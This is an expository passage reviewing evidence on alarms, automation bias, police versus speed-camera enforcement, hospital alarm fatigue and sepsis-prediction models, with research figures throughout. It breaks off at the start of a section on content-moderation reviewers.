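The students with no alarm took 0.82 seconds on average to respond to a failure, and those with the perfect alarm took 0.42. Those whose alarm missed failures took 0.88 seconds, about the same as with no alarm, while those whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.91 seconds. The students in the false-alarm group also became worse at telling a failure from a normal reading than those with no alarm.

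Dixon and colleagues had expected false alarms to make people slow to act on an alarm, but the students with false alarms also steered badly while the alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge then. They apparently kept checking it anyway, perhaps because the false alarms made them doubt that the alarm would catch every failure.

This result counts against the common practice of adding warnings as a precaution, but it does not show that false alarms are worse than misses in general. Both faulty alarms were far worse than any a sensible engineer would install, and failures occurred in half of the trials. The students could also read the gauge themselves, which made a missed alarm fairly harmless, whereas someone relying on a smoke detector in an empty building has no gauge to check.

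Drivers may have the same trouble with false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* describes two experiments with road scenes. In the first, the warnings erred only in timing, and an early warning helped people find a hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner, even though only 80 percent of the warnings were reliable. In the second, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings didn't help people, however reliable they were. The experiments also differed in how common hazards were, which may explain some of the difference in results.

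### Trusting the machine too much

The students with bad alarms trusted them too little. Automation bias is the opposite mistake, trusting a machine too much. Its two forms are omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both in 1999, and Skitka also describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, and half had an aid that told them when to respond to the gauges and the map. They knew that the gauges and the map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. Over 100 events, the aid failed to mention six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

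Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't mention, or 41 percent. Students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

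The person and the aid did not fail independently. Together they let about 2.4 of every 100 events go undetected, but this would have been only about 0.2 if the aided students had stayed as watchful as those without an aid. An engineer who multiplied the miss rate of unaided people by the aid's miss rate would therefore underestimate the joint failures by a factor of more than thirteen.

Even so, the aided students responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events on average, against 84 for the others. But the aid also concentrated their remaining errors on the events it got wrong. Whether it is worth using depends on which events those are, since a higher average may not make up for missing the most dangerous ones.

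Skitka tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors, with 144 students flying either alone or in pairs. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they weren't free to watch the whole time. Telling people that they must verify every instruction didn't help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each one. Only explaining the two kinds of error had any effect, lowering commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six compared with ordinary training, but it didn't reduce omissions.

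People make similar errors with medical software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. When the system failed to warn them of a mistake, they missed more mistakes than they did with no warnings at all. They also accepted 52 to 66 percent of its false warnings. They accepted the most in the simplest cases, which suggests that a heavy workload isn't the only reason people defer to a machine.

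More recent experiments have tested how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. In a study that *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 and 46 percent correctly, so even they were wrong more often than not when the advice was wrong. These figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so they don't show how many of the mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

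*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) tested whether people judge a machine's advice better when they can see more of how it works. The machine, an aid called Caskade, recommended manoeuvres. People followed its advice 75 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they noticed some of its mistakes. Those who saw more of how it worked followed its wrong advice 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that transparency helped.

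### From students to trained staff

In these experiments, a person's miss rate depends on the conditions. The same person may catch nearly everything in the first half hour, or when targets are common, but miss a third of the targets when they are rare. Earlier alarms and other tasks also affect how a person responds to the next alarm. A simple threshold device doesn't have these problems. A speed camera with a fixed limit is no more likely to miss a speeding car because the last thousand drivers obeyed the law. But it can't notice that an instruction makes no sense and ignore it, as some of the students did.

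A short test full of violations will therefore usually overestimate how well a human enforcer performs. Frequent violations lower the enforcer's threshold for reporting one, and the test ends before boredom sets in. People also tend to be more careful when they know someone is counting their mistakes.

Other features of the laboratory make people look worse than they are. Most participants were students who had practised for only a few minutes, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. A plant operator with ten years' experience may know that a certain alarm always goes off when a pump starts, and can telephone a colleague to check. The results from radiologists and screeners show that training doesn't make people immune, but the effect may be a different size in professionals than in students.

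The experiments are also too short to show how people change over months. Fleck and Mitroff's lasted about 80 minutes, and Manzey and colleagues measured responses to alarms over two 13-minute blocks. Staff who hear mostly false alarms for a year might learn to recognise the true ones, or might stop listening altogether.

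## Police officers and speed cameras compared on the same streets

Outside the laboratory, enforcers deal for years with people who don't know they are being studied. In 2019 Chicago police made nearly 650,000 traffic stops, and the city's speed cameras issued more than 700,000 tickets. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) compared both with the racial make-up of the drivers on each road.

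Earlier researchers had usually compared the drivers police stopped with the residents of the surrounding neighbourhood, but residents are a poor guide to who is driving there because many drivers are only passing through. Xu and colleagues instead used data from Replica, a company that models travel from mobile phone location signals. Replica generates a "synthetic" population meant to match the real drivers, including their race. According to Dean's *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police* (2024), the data covered 46 million trips on a typical day in 2020, before the pandemic.

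On streets where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under 50 percent of the camera tickets but less than 20 percent of the police stops, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024). On streets where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 percent of the tickets and 70 percent of the stops. On those streets, police were therefore about 2.3 times as likely to stop a Black driver as a non-Black driver, while cameras were about 1.2 times as likely to ticket one. The researchers don't know why Black drivers received slightly more than their share of camera tickets.

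Police stops and camera tickets covered different offences, though. More than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 were for licence plates, registration or equipment, according to Levinson's *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (2024). People with little money may be more likely to drive with a broken tail light, so part of the gap could come from which offences police enforce rather than which drivers they choose to stop. The locations also differed somewhat, because police can stop a driver anywhere, while Chicago's speed cameras are only near parks and schools.

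The researchers also used the race in the police report for stops but inferred race for tickets from the census tract of the address on the ticket, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. This method would not show whether the Black residents of a mixed tract got more tickets than their white neighbours, so the cameras may look more even-handed than they are.

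*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compares Lyft drivers in Florida travelling at the same speed, which avoids the problem of different offences. It covers 222,838 drivers and finds that police were 24 to 33 percent more likely to cite minority drivers than white drivers. This is strong evidence of bias, but the gap is much smaller than in Chicago. The locations differ and Lyft drivers aren't typical, but the smaller gap suggests that the Chicago figures overstate how unequally officers treat drivers who commit the same offence.

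### Officers who write down a lower speed

An officer who stops a speeding driver decides what speed to write on the ticket. In Florida, the fine for driving 10 miles per hour over the limit is about $75 higher than the fine for 9. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021) studied tickets that the state's highway patrol wrote between 2005 and 2015. More than 30 percent were for exactly 9 miles per hour over the limit, and less than 1 percent were for 8 or 10. About a third of the officers wrote hardly any tickets for 9, so drivers can't have been aiming for that speed. The other officers had often measured a higher speed and written down a lower one.

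White drivers got this discount more often. Tickets for exactly 9 mph over the limit made up 34 percent of white drivers' tickets and 25 percent of minority drivers', according to Goncalves and Mello's Econofact article *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021). Minority drivers may have been going faster, but the records don't include the speed the officer measured, so Goncalves and Mello compared drivers' speeds using tickets from officers who never gave discounts. On those tickets, minority drivers were only about 1 mph faster on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Goncalves and Mello (2018) estimated that faster driving explained 17 percent of the gap within an area and unequal treatment the other 83 percent.

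This method works only if strict and lenient officers stop similar drivers. Goncalves and Mello checked this and found that, at a given place and time, a driver's characteristics didn't predict whether the driver would meet a strict or a lenient officer. But they had no data on drivers who got off with a warning, so they may have missed some of the leniency.

Many officers showed no racial bias, but an officer at the 90th percentile of bias was nearly twice as likely to give a discount to a white driver as to a minority driver. About 42 percent of officers accounted for the whole gap, so dismissing the worst 5 percent would hardly reduce it. Moving officers between counties would reduce it far more, because the strictest officers tended to work in counties with many minority drivers.

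Discretion could still be worth having if officers used it to make the roads safer. Gonçalves and Mello (2023), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, tested this with nearly 1.7 million tickets, comparing drivers ticketed by strict officers with drivers ticketed by lenient ones on the same beat and shift. Raising a fine by $125 cut a driver's chance of another traffic offence in the next year by 1.6 percentage points. Officers tended to give the full fine to the drivers most likely to reoffend, but those drivers responded least to it. If every driver had received the full fine, the reoffending rate would have been about 2 percent lower.

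The loss is small, and Gonçalves and Mello point out that the officers may have been trying to be fair rather than to prevent as many offences as possible. But the main argument for preferring officers to cameras is their judgement, and here it made the roads slightly less safe.

### Where the cameras stand

Cameras apply the same rule to every passing driver, but the city decides where to put them. In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, Sutton and Tilahun (2022) analysed 2.7 million tickets that Chicago's cameras issued to residents between 2016 and 2019. Households in majority-Black areas received the most tickets, although they didn't have significantly more cameras nearby. ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* reports about four tickets per household in majority-Black ZIP codes from 2015 to 2019, and fewer than two in majority-white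 ones.

Road design explains some of the difference. ProPublica describes a speed camera on West 127th Street, in a majority-Black neighbourhood, where four lanes of traffic run past a steel plant. In 2020 that camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 miles per hour over the limit. A camera on West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer neighbourhood, issued five such tickets. The limit is 30 miles per hour on both streets, but West Montrose has two lanes and a concrete island that drivers have to steer around.

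These findings are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, as a hypothetical example with two equally busy roads shows. On the first road, 80 percent of drivers are Black and the camera issues 1,000 tickets. On the second, 20 percent are Black and the camera issues 100. If each camera tickets drivers in proportion to the traffic on its road, Black drivers get 820 of the 1,100 tickets, or 75 percent, even though they are only half of all drivers. Comparing each camera's tickets with the traffic on its own road can't reveal this overall disparity.

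The tickets on West 127th Street aren't false alarms if the drivers were speeding. But Sutton and Tilahun found little relationship between how many tickets a camera issued and how much it improved safety, so a camera that issues thousands of tickets may not make the street much safer. The fines also hurt low-income residents more. They incurred extra fees, such as late penalties, on 46 percent of their tickets, compared with 17 percent for upper-income residents.

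### How many speeding drivers each one catches

Cameras catch far more speeding drivers than officers do. In England and Wales, excluding London's Metropolitan Police, cameras detected 98 percent of the 2.5 million speeding offences recorded in 2024, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026). Officers detected the other 50,000 or so. In New York, police issued about 107,970 speeding summonses in all of 2021, according to the City of New York. The city's cameras issued 1,193,256 tickets in three months of that year, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Speed Camera Update* (2022).

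These counts don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many drivers were speeding. The rate is surely high for both officers and cameras. The Home Office figures amount to about one recorded motoring offence of any kind per 100,000 miles driven, so a typical driver who covers 10,000 miles a year would have one recorded about once a decade.

Officers also find dangers that a speed camera can't. Twenty-six police forces in England and Wales carried out 167,095 breath tests in 2024, and drivers tested positive or refused in 24,823 of them.

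New York doesn't seem to have the ideal arrangement, in which cameras identify the worst drivers and police deal with them. The vehicles that cameras catch most often are less likely to get police tickets, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). A police ticket can put points on the driver's licence and raise their insurance premium. A camera fine adds no points, and state law forbids insurers to charge more because of it. Someone who speeds past cameras every week can therefore keep paying $50 each time and keep driving.

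Enforcement still varies across a country when cameras are used. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, reports that detection rates differ significantly between police forces, and lists local priorities, money and the availability of equipment among the likely reasons. A driver gets the same treatment from two cameras with the same settings, but one police force may run many more cameras than another.

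### What cameras do to speeds and crashes

Catching drivers is useful mainly if it makes them slow down. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies and found that speeds and crashes consistently fell where authorities installed cameras. The studies were too varied, and many of them too weak, to show how large the reductions were.

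The effect of speed cameras is hard to measure, partly because authorities often put them where there have recently been many crashes. Some of those crashes were bad luck, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. Sutton and Tilahun allowed for this by estimating how many crashes each site would have had without a camera. Across 101 Chicago sites, there were 15 percent fewer fatal and severe-injury crashes than expected, or 36 fewer over three years. About 70 percent of the sites became safer.

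In New York, the average number of notices from each fixed camera site fell from 123 a day in 2014 to fewer than 10 in 2022, according to the New York City Comptroller. A rise in rejected events, many of them for fake or covered plates, can explain only a little of the drop. With rejected events included, each site would have averaged about 137 events a day in 2014 and at most about 18 in 2022. But the city added many cameras in between, and the newer sites may have had less speeding to begin with.

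Ontario offers a cleaner test because the province banned all municipal speed cameras at once, from 14 November 2025. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) compares speeds while the cameras were running with speeds that city staff measured for three days at each of 104 former camera sites.

| Speed over the limit | Share of vehicles with cameras | Share after removal |
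|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 11–15 km/h | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 16 km/h or more | 0.6% | 2.9% |

The share of vehicles over the limit more than doubled, from about 20 to 44 percent, and the share of the fastest drivers rose almost fivefold. CP24 (2026) reports that speeds rose at 101 of the 104 sites. Toronto had checked its temporary equipment against working cameras and found readings differed by less than 1 km/h on average, so the change of instrument can't explain much of the increase.

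Toronto had no comparison group of streets that had never had cameras, so the season or some other change could have contributed, but an earlier study makes that less likely to be the main reason. Toronto Metropolitan University (2025) found that speeding fell by 45 percent while mobile cameras were in the city's school zones and returned to its previous level after the cameras were removed. Drivers apparently responded to the cameras rather than to the speed limit.

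It is too early to say whether the ban has caused more deaths. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions from December 2025 to May 2026, and between 16 and 25 in the same months of each of the previous four years. Only two of the 25 most recent collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. Ending the programme also threatened human enforcement, because the programme had been paying for school crossing guards and 18 traffic police officers.

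### The same rule for everyone

In March 2021 Chicago began fining drivers whom its speed cameras caught going as little as 6 miles per hour over the limit. ProPublica reported that one driver, Rodney Perry, got five tickets that year for going 6 or 7 over, none of which he would have received under the old threshold. If the city had given its police officers the same instruction, some would probably have followed it strictly and others would have kept letting such drivers off. Uneven enforcement would have been less fair, but it would also have reduced the effect of a bad rule.

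Cameras remove the differences between individual officers, including much of the racial bias in whom officers stop and how leniently they treat them. The Chicago comparison supports this, but Xu and colleagues tested who got tickets, not whether the speed limit was sensible, the site well chosen or the speed reading correct. A camera that wrongly recorded every passing car as speeding would issue tickets in exact proportion to the traffic and look perfectly fair by their measure.

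## Hospital records of alarms and overridden alerts

Most hospital devices can only warn a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to act, whereas a speed camera issues a ticket whether or not anyone nearby is paying attention. Hospital computers log the warnings and many of the responses. Researchers can use these logs to study staff who have dealt with warnings for years, which no laboratory experiment can do.

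### How a bedside monitor decides to sound

An intensive-care monitor tracks a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when one of them stays outside a set range for a few seconds. Its software also looks for abnormal heart rhythms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) studied monitors on which the most serious alarms beep until someone silences them, lesser ones beep once or twice, and the least serious appear only as text. A patient brushing their teeth can shake the electrodes enough to set off the most serious kind of alarm.

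A missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient within minutes, while a false alarm sends a nurse on a short, unnecessary walk. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that manufacturers therefore deliberately choose settings that produce many false alarms. For example, when the heart's main pumping chambers stop, the upper chambers can still produce small electrical waves. If a monitor counted these as heartbeats, it would not sound an alarm while the patient died. The US standard is for monitors to ignore any wave below 0.15 millivolts, but manufacturers use a higher cut-off, such as 0.5. Some patients' real heartbeats produce waves smaller than that, so the monitor wrongly reports that their hearts have paused or stopped.

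Hospitals also make manufacturers' alarm settings more cautious. The hospital in Drew and colleagues' study lowered the upper heart-rate limit from the manufacturer's 150 beats per minute to 130. It also added a sound to the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm. The manufacturer had set that alarm to show only silent text, and treatment guidelines say the rhythm needs no treatment.

Prescribing software bases its warnings on stored rules instead of sensors, and many systems also show reminders, such as when a patient is due for a flu vaccine. The rules can use only what someone has entered in the record in a form the software can read, so the doctor often knows a good reason to ignore a warning.

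### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive-care units of the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurses with doctorates then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8 percent were false. When two of them judged the same alarm separately, they agreed 95 percent of the time. One patient with very small heartbeats produced 45 percent of the alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the others were false too.

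The share of false alarms was 97 percent for one kind of slow rhythm but only 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A nurse who learned from experience that nine alarms in ten are false, and treated them all alike, would greatly underestimate the chance that an alarm for ventricular fibrillation, one of the most lethal rhythms, was real.

True alarms can be useless as well. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can be deadly, but guidelines recommend treating it in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. The monitors correctly detected it 168 times, not counting one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 were life-threatening. If the monitors had waited 10 seconds before sounding, they would have raised 85 percent fewer true alarms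 of this kind and still caught all 12. Waiting the full 30 seconds would have been dangerous, because the patients in those 12 episodes were in cardiac arrest.

Many of the false alarms were avoidable. In 91 percent of the false reports of a stopped heart, at least one of the seven electrical signals the monitor was recording clearly showed a heartbeat. The software did not use all seven. Staff could also have prevented some alarms. One patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, just above the hospital's limit, and nobody raised the limit or silenced the alarms for a rhythm problem the staff already knew about.

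A third of the alarms were for extra heartbeats. In the late 1960s doctors thought these led to cardiac arrest and gave drugs to suppress them, so designers built alarms to detect them. In 1989 a large trial showed that patients who took the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. The monitors still raised alarms for extra heartbeats 24 years later, although the hospital had set those alarms to make no sound. This is an unusual kind of silent drift, because medical knowledge changed while the patients stayed the same.

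### Deaths after unanswered alarms

In 2010 a patient at a well-known US hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. According to Drew and colleagues, federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The Joint Commission (2013), which accredits US hospitals, issued a national warning about alarm fatigue. Its database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, according to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation. Eighty of the patients died and 13 permanently lost some function. The US Food and Drug Administration separately counted 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010 (Becker's ASC, *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*). The two counts may overlap, and both are probably too low because hospitals don't report every case. Neither count shows how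 many of the deaths were due to alarm fatigue rather than, say, a badly chosen setting.

The Joint Commission estimated that 85 to 99 percent of alarms need no action from staff. In response, it said, staff stop noticing the sounds, turn down the volume, move the limits outside the safe range or switch the alarm off, according to Health Data Management's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Fatigue*. The last three are deliberate, and each looks like a sensible way to get work done when there are no emergencies.

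### Overridden drug alerts and repeated reminders

Doctors override between 49 and 96 percent of drug alerts, according to a review that Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Their own study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. These clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of 326,203 drug alerts but about a fifth of their reminders.

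An acceptance rate below 1 percent means either that almost all the alerts were useless or that clinicians were dismissing some that mattered. Ancker and colleagues couldn't tell which. They say overrides are frequently justified but don't say what share were, because nobody could review more than a million alerts and reminders by hand. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent of drug alerts and physicians 0.2 percent, so at least one of the two groups was probably not responding ideally.

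Ancker and colleagues found that for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, the chance of accepting any one of them was 30 percent lower. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent of them accepts 0.6 per visit. If the number of reminders causes this drop, a fourth reminder would lower the acceptance rate to 14 percent, or 0.56 per visit, so it would not increase the number accepted. But the study compared different clinicians rather than adding reminders as an experiment, so something else about clinicians with many reminders could explain part of the difference.

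About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats that the same clinician had already been shown for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders also fell by 10 percent with each five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats. After overriding a drug alert, clinicians overrode its repeats 99.9 percent of the time. Overriding a repeat is reasonable if nothing about the patient has changed, since the clinician has already considered the alert and made a decision.

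### Worn down or right to ignore them

Alarm fatigue could mean two things. Staff may become desensitised and stop responding even to warnings that matter. Or they may have learned that a certain warning is uninformative and rightly ignore it, as some students in Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant did. A new sound or colour might help desensitised staff, but staff who ignore useless warnings need better ones.

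Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking clinicians' acceptance of six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians tire of a reminder, acceptance should start high and then fall. This happened with only one, a flu-vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders are a small sample, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been desensitised before the new ones arrived. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

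*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, although nurses who hear more alarms should be more fatigued if desensitisation builds up with exposure. The survey was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and nurses who can't stand the noise may cut their hours or leave. Some clinicians aren't tired of alerts because they already disregard them. One interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the alerts were never good enough to rely on.

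The most worrying evidence comes from a study of warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts dangerously with many drugs. Experts reviewed patients' charts to decide which overrides had been inappropriate. According to Ancker and colleagues, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. So even if doctors are right to dismiss each minor alert, seeing many at once seems to make them more likely to dismiss an important one.

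### Predicting sepsis

More accurate warnings should reduce the problem, and hospitals have tried hardest to develop them for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for something else. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from data in their record and alerts staff when the score is high.

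In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7 percent involved sepsis. The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent had sepsis. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63 percent of the time, a measure called the AUC. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent.

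University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the shortfall in accuracy mainly to the training data. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated each case from when a clinician began to act. The model therefore learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already recognised. As a second checker, it would tend to miss the cases that doctors miss, where an alert is most useful.

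Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC was between 82 and 92 percent, and it performed better than the old one at every site. When each version was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one. More than 100 health organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

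The new version would seem worse to a nurse than these results suggest. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can set it off repeatedly. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour in hospital until a blood count is available, so the test excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60 percent of the rest, it caught about 42 percent of all cases there.

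The hospitals also needed different thresholds to catch the same 60 percent, with a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. At a threshold low enough to catch 82 percent of cases, 11 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But that share depends on how sepsis is defined. The same 198,494 visits included 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases, depending on which of three official definitions was used. Under the narrowest definition, only about 7 percent of flags were correct at the threshold Dutta and colleagues chose for it.

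*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system that uses a large language model to filter uncertain alerts from COMPOSER, an older model that uses only measurements and other structured data. When COMPOSER's risk score is very high, the system alerts a nurse at once. When the score is borderline, the language model searches the doctors' and nurses' notes for symptoms, and the system checks whether another illness explains them better. In two San Diego emergency departments, this raised the share of correct alerts from 25 to 58 percent and cut false alarms to a quarter of their previous level, while the share of cases caught stayed at 71 percent. The filter probably works because the notes contain information that COMPOSER does not use.

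| System | Patients with sepsis | Cases caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan (University of Michigan IHPI) | 7% | 33% | 12% |
| Epic version 1, four systems (Wong and colleagues) | 2–6% | 60% | 7–14% |
| Epic version 2, four systems (Wong and colleagues) | 2–6% | 60% | 13–26% |
| Epic version 2, Boston area (Dutta and colleagues) | 3% | 82% | 11% |
| COMPOSER with language model (Shashikumar and colleagues) | 18% | 71% | 58% |

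Much of the last row's large advantage over the others comes from a higher base rate of sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues' results imply that the filtered system wrongly flagged about 11 or 12 percent of patients without sepsis. With the same error rates in a hospital where 3.5 percent of patients have sepsis, only about 18 percent of its flags would be correct. This estimate may be too low, because the study selected its patients, and those it left out may have been easier to classify. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so a doctor's visit to those patients wouldn't have been wasted.

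### Whether fewer or better alerts help patients

Removing useless alerts can lower the override rate even if staff respond to the remaining alerts as they did before. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 percent of drug-interaction alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86 percent afterwards. Suppose the pharmacists had been getting 100 alerts and overriding 93, and the hospital removed 50 that they would have overridden anyway. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 percent, without having become more attentive. The change would still have saved them time.

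Other ways of cutting alarms also lack evidence about harm. One analysis that Drew and colleagues cite found that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 before sounding an alarm could remove 70 percent of alarms, but it used old recordings and couldn't show whether the delay would have harmed any patient. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert, there were far fewer alerts, but most of those left were still false. Some hospitals have turned off the alarms on wearable monitors because nurses couldn't cope with them, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*.

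There is better evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68 percent of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent in the other group.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. One study found 18.7 percent fewer deaths among patients whose care teams confirmed a sepsis alert within three hours. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that teams may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients do better anyway. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that 1.21 percent of patients died after staff could see the Epic model's output, compared with an expected 1.82 percent without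 it. A drop of a third is hard to believe, because only about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and the model would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths.

A hospital can also take the first decision away from the nurse by using a system that calls the emergency team automatically when its model predicts trouble. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of one such system. The team went out more often and fewer patients died, though this too is only an association. Nurses can't hold up the call by ignoring an alert, but if the system raises too many false alarms, the emergency team may stop hurrying.

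### A second nurse

Many hospitals also require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine, such as insulin, before one of them gives it. The check is independent only if the second nurse reads the order and works out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse holds up a syringe and asks a busy colleague to confirm that it contains four units, the colleague may correctly confirm the amount without noticing that the order was for something else.

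In THERP's terms, the second check is then highly dependent on the first. Hospital records can't show which kind of check took place because the nurses sign the same form either way, so someone has to watch them at work to find out.

### A failure of the pair

The monitor that reported a stopped heart in a patient with small heartbeats was working as its makers intended, and a nurse who learned to ignore that patient's alarms would have been right nearly every time. But the same habit could let the patient die when the heart really did stop. Alarm fatigue is therefore a failure of the monitor and the nurse together, and testing the monitor alone will not reveal it.

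Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of emergencies and nurses respond in time to 90 percent of its alarms. Together they catch about 89 percent of emergencies. A more sensitive setting might raise detection to 99.9 percent, but if the additional false alarms reduce the nurses' response rate to 80 percent, together they catch only about 80 percent. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the new setting as safer, because the monitor's own miss rate has fallen by nine-tenths.

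Staff also get used to the absence of alerts. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian and colleagues (2017) found that four of 226 alert rules at an Oregon hospital were faulty. Some had stopped producing alerts, and nobody had noticed any of the four faults.

Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors should help staff adjust alarm limits safely. If a patient's heart rate stays at 135, the monitor could prompt the nurse to consider raising the limit, and then to consider restoring it once treatment has brought the rate down. The second prompt matters more, because a limit raised for a good reason can hide a later emergency if no one restores it.

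## Error figures from content moderation

When the pandemic reached Europe and the United States in March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent content reviewers home and relied more on their classifiers. The companies' published figures from before and after the change give some idea of what the reviewers had been contributing.

### When the reviewers went home

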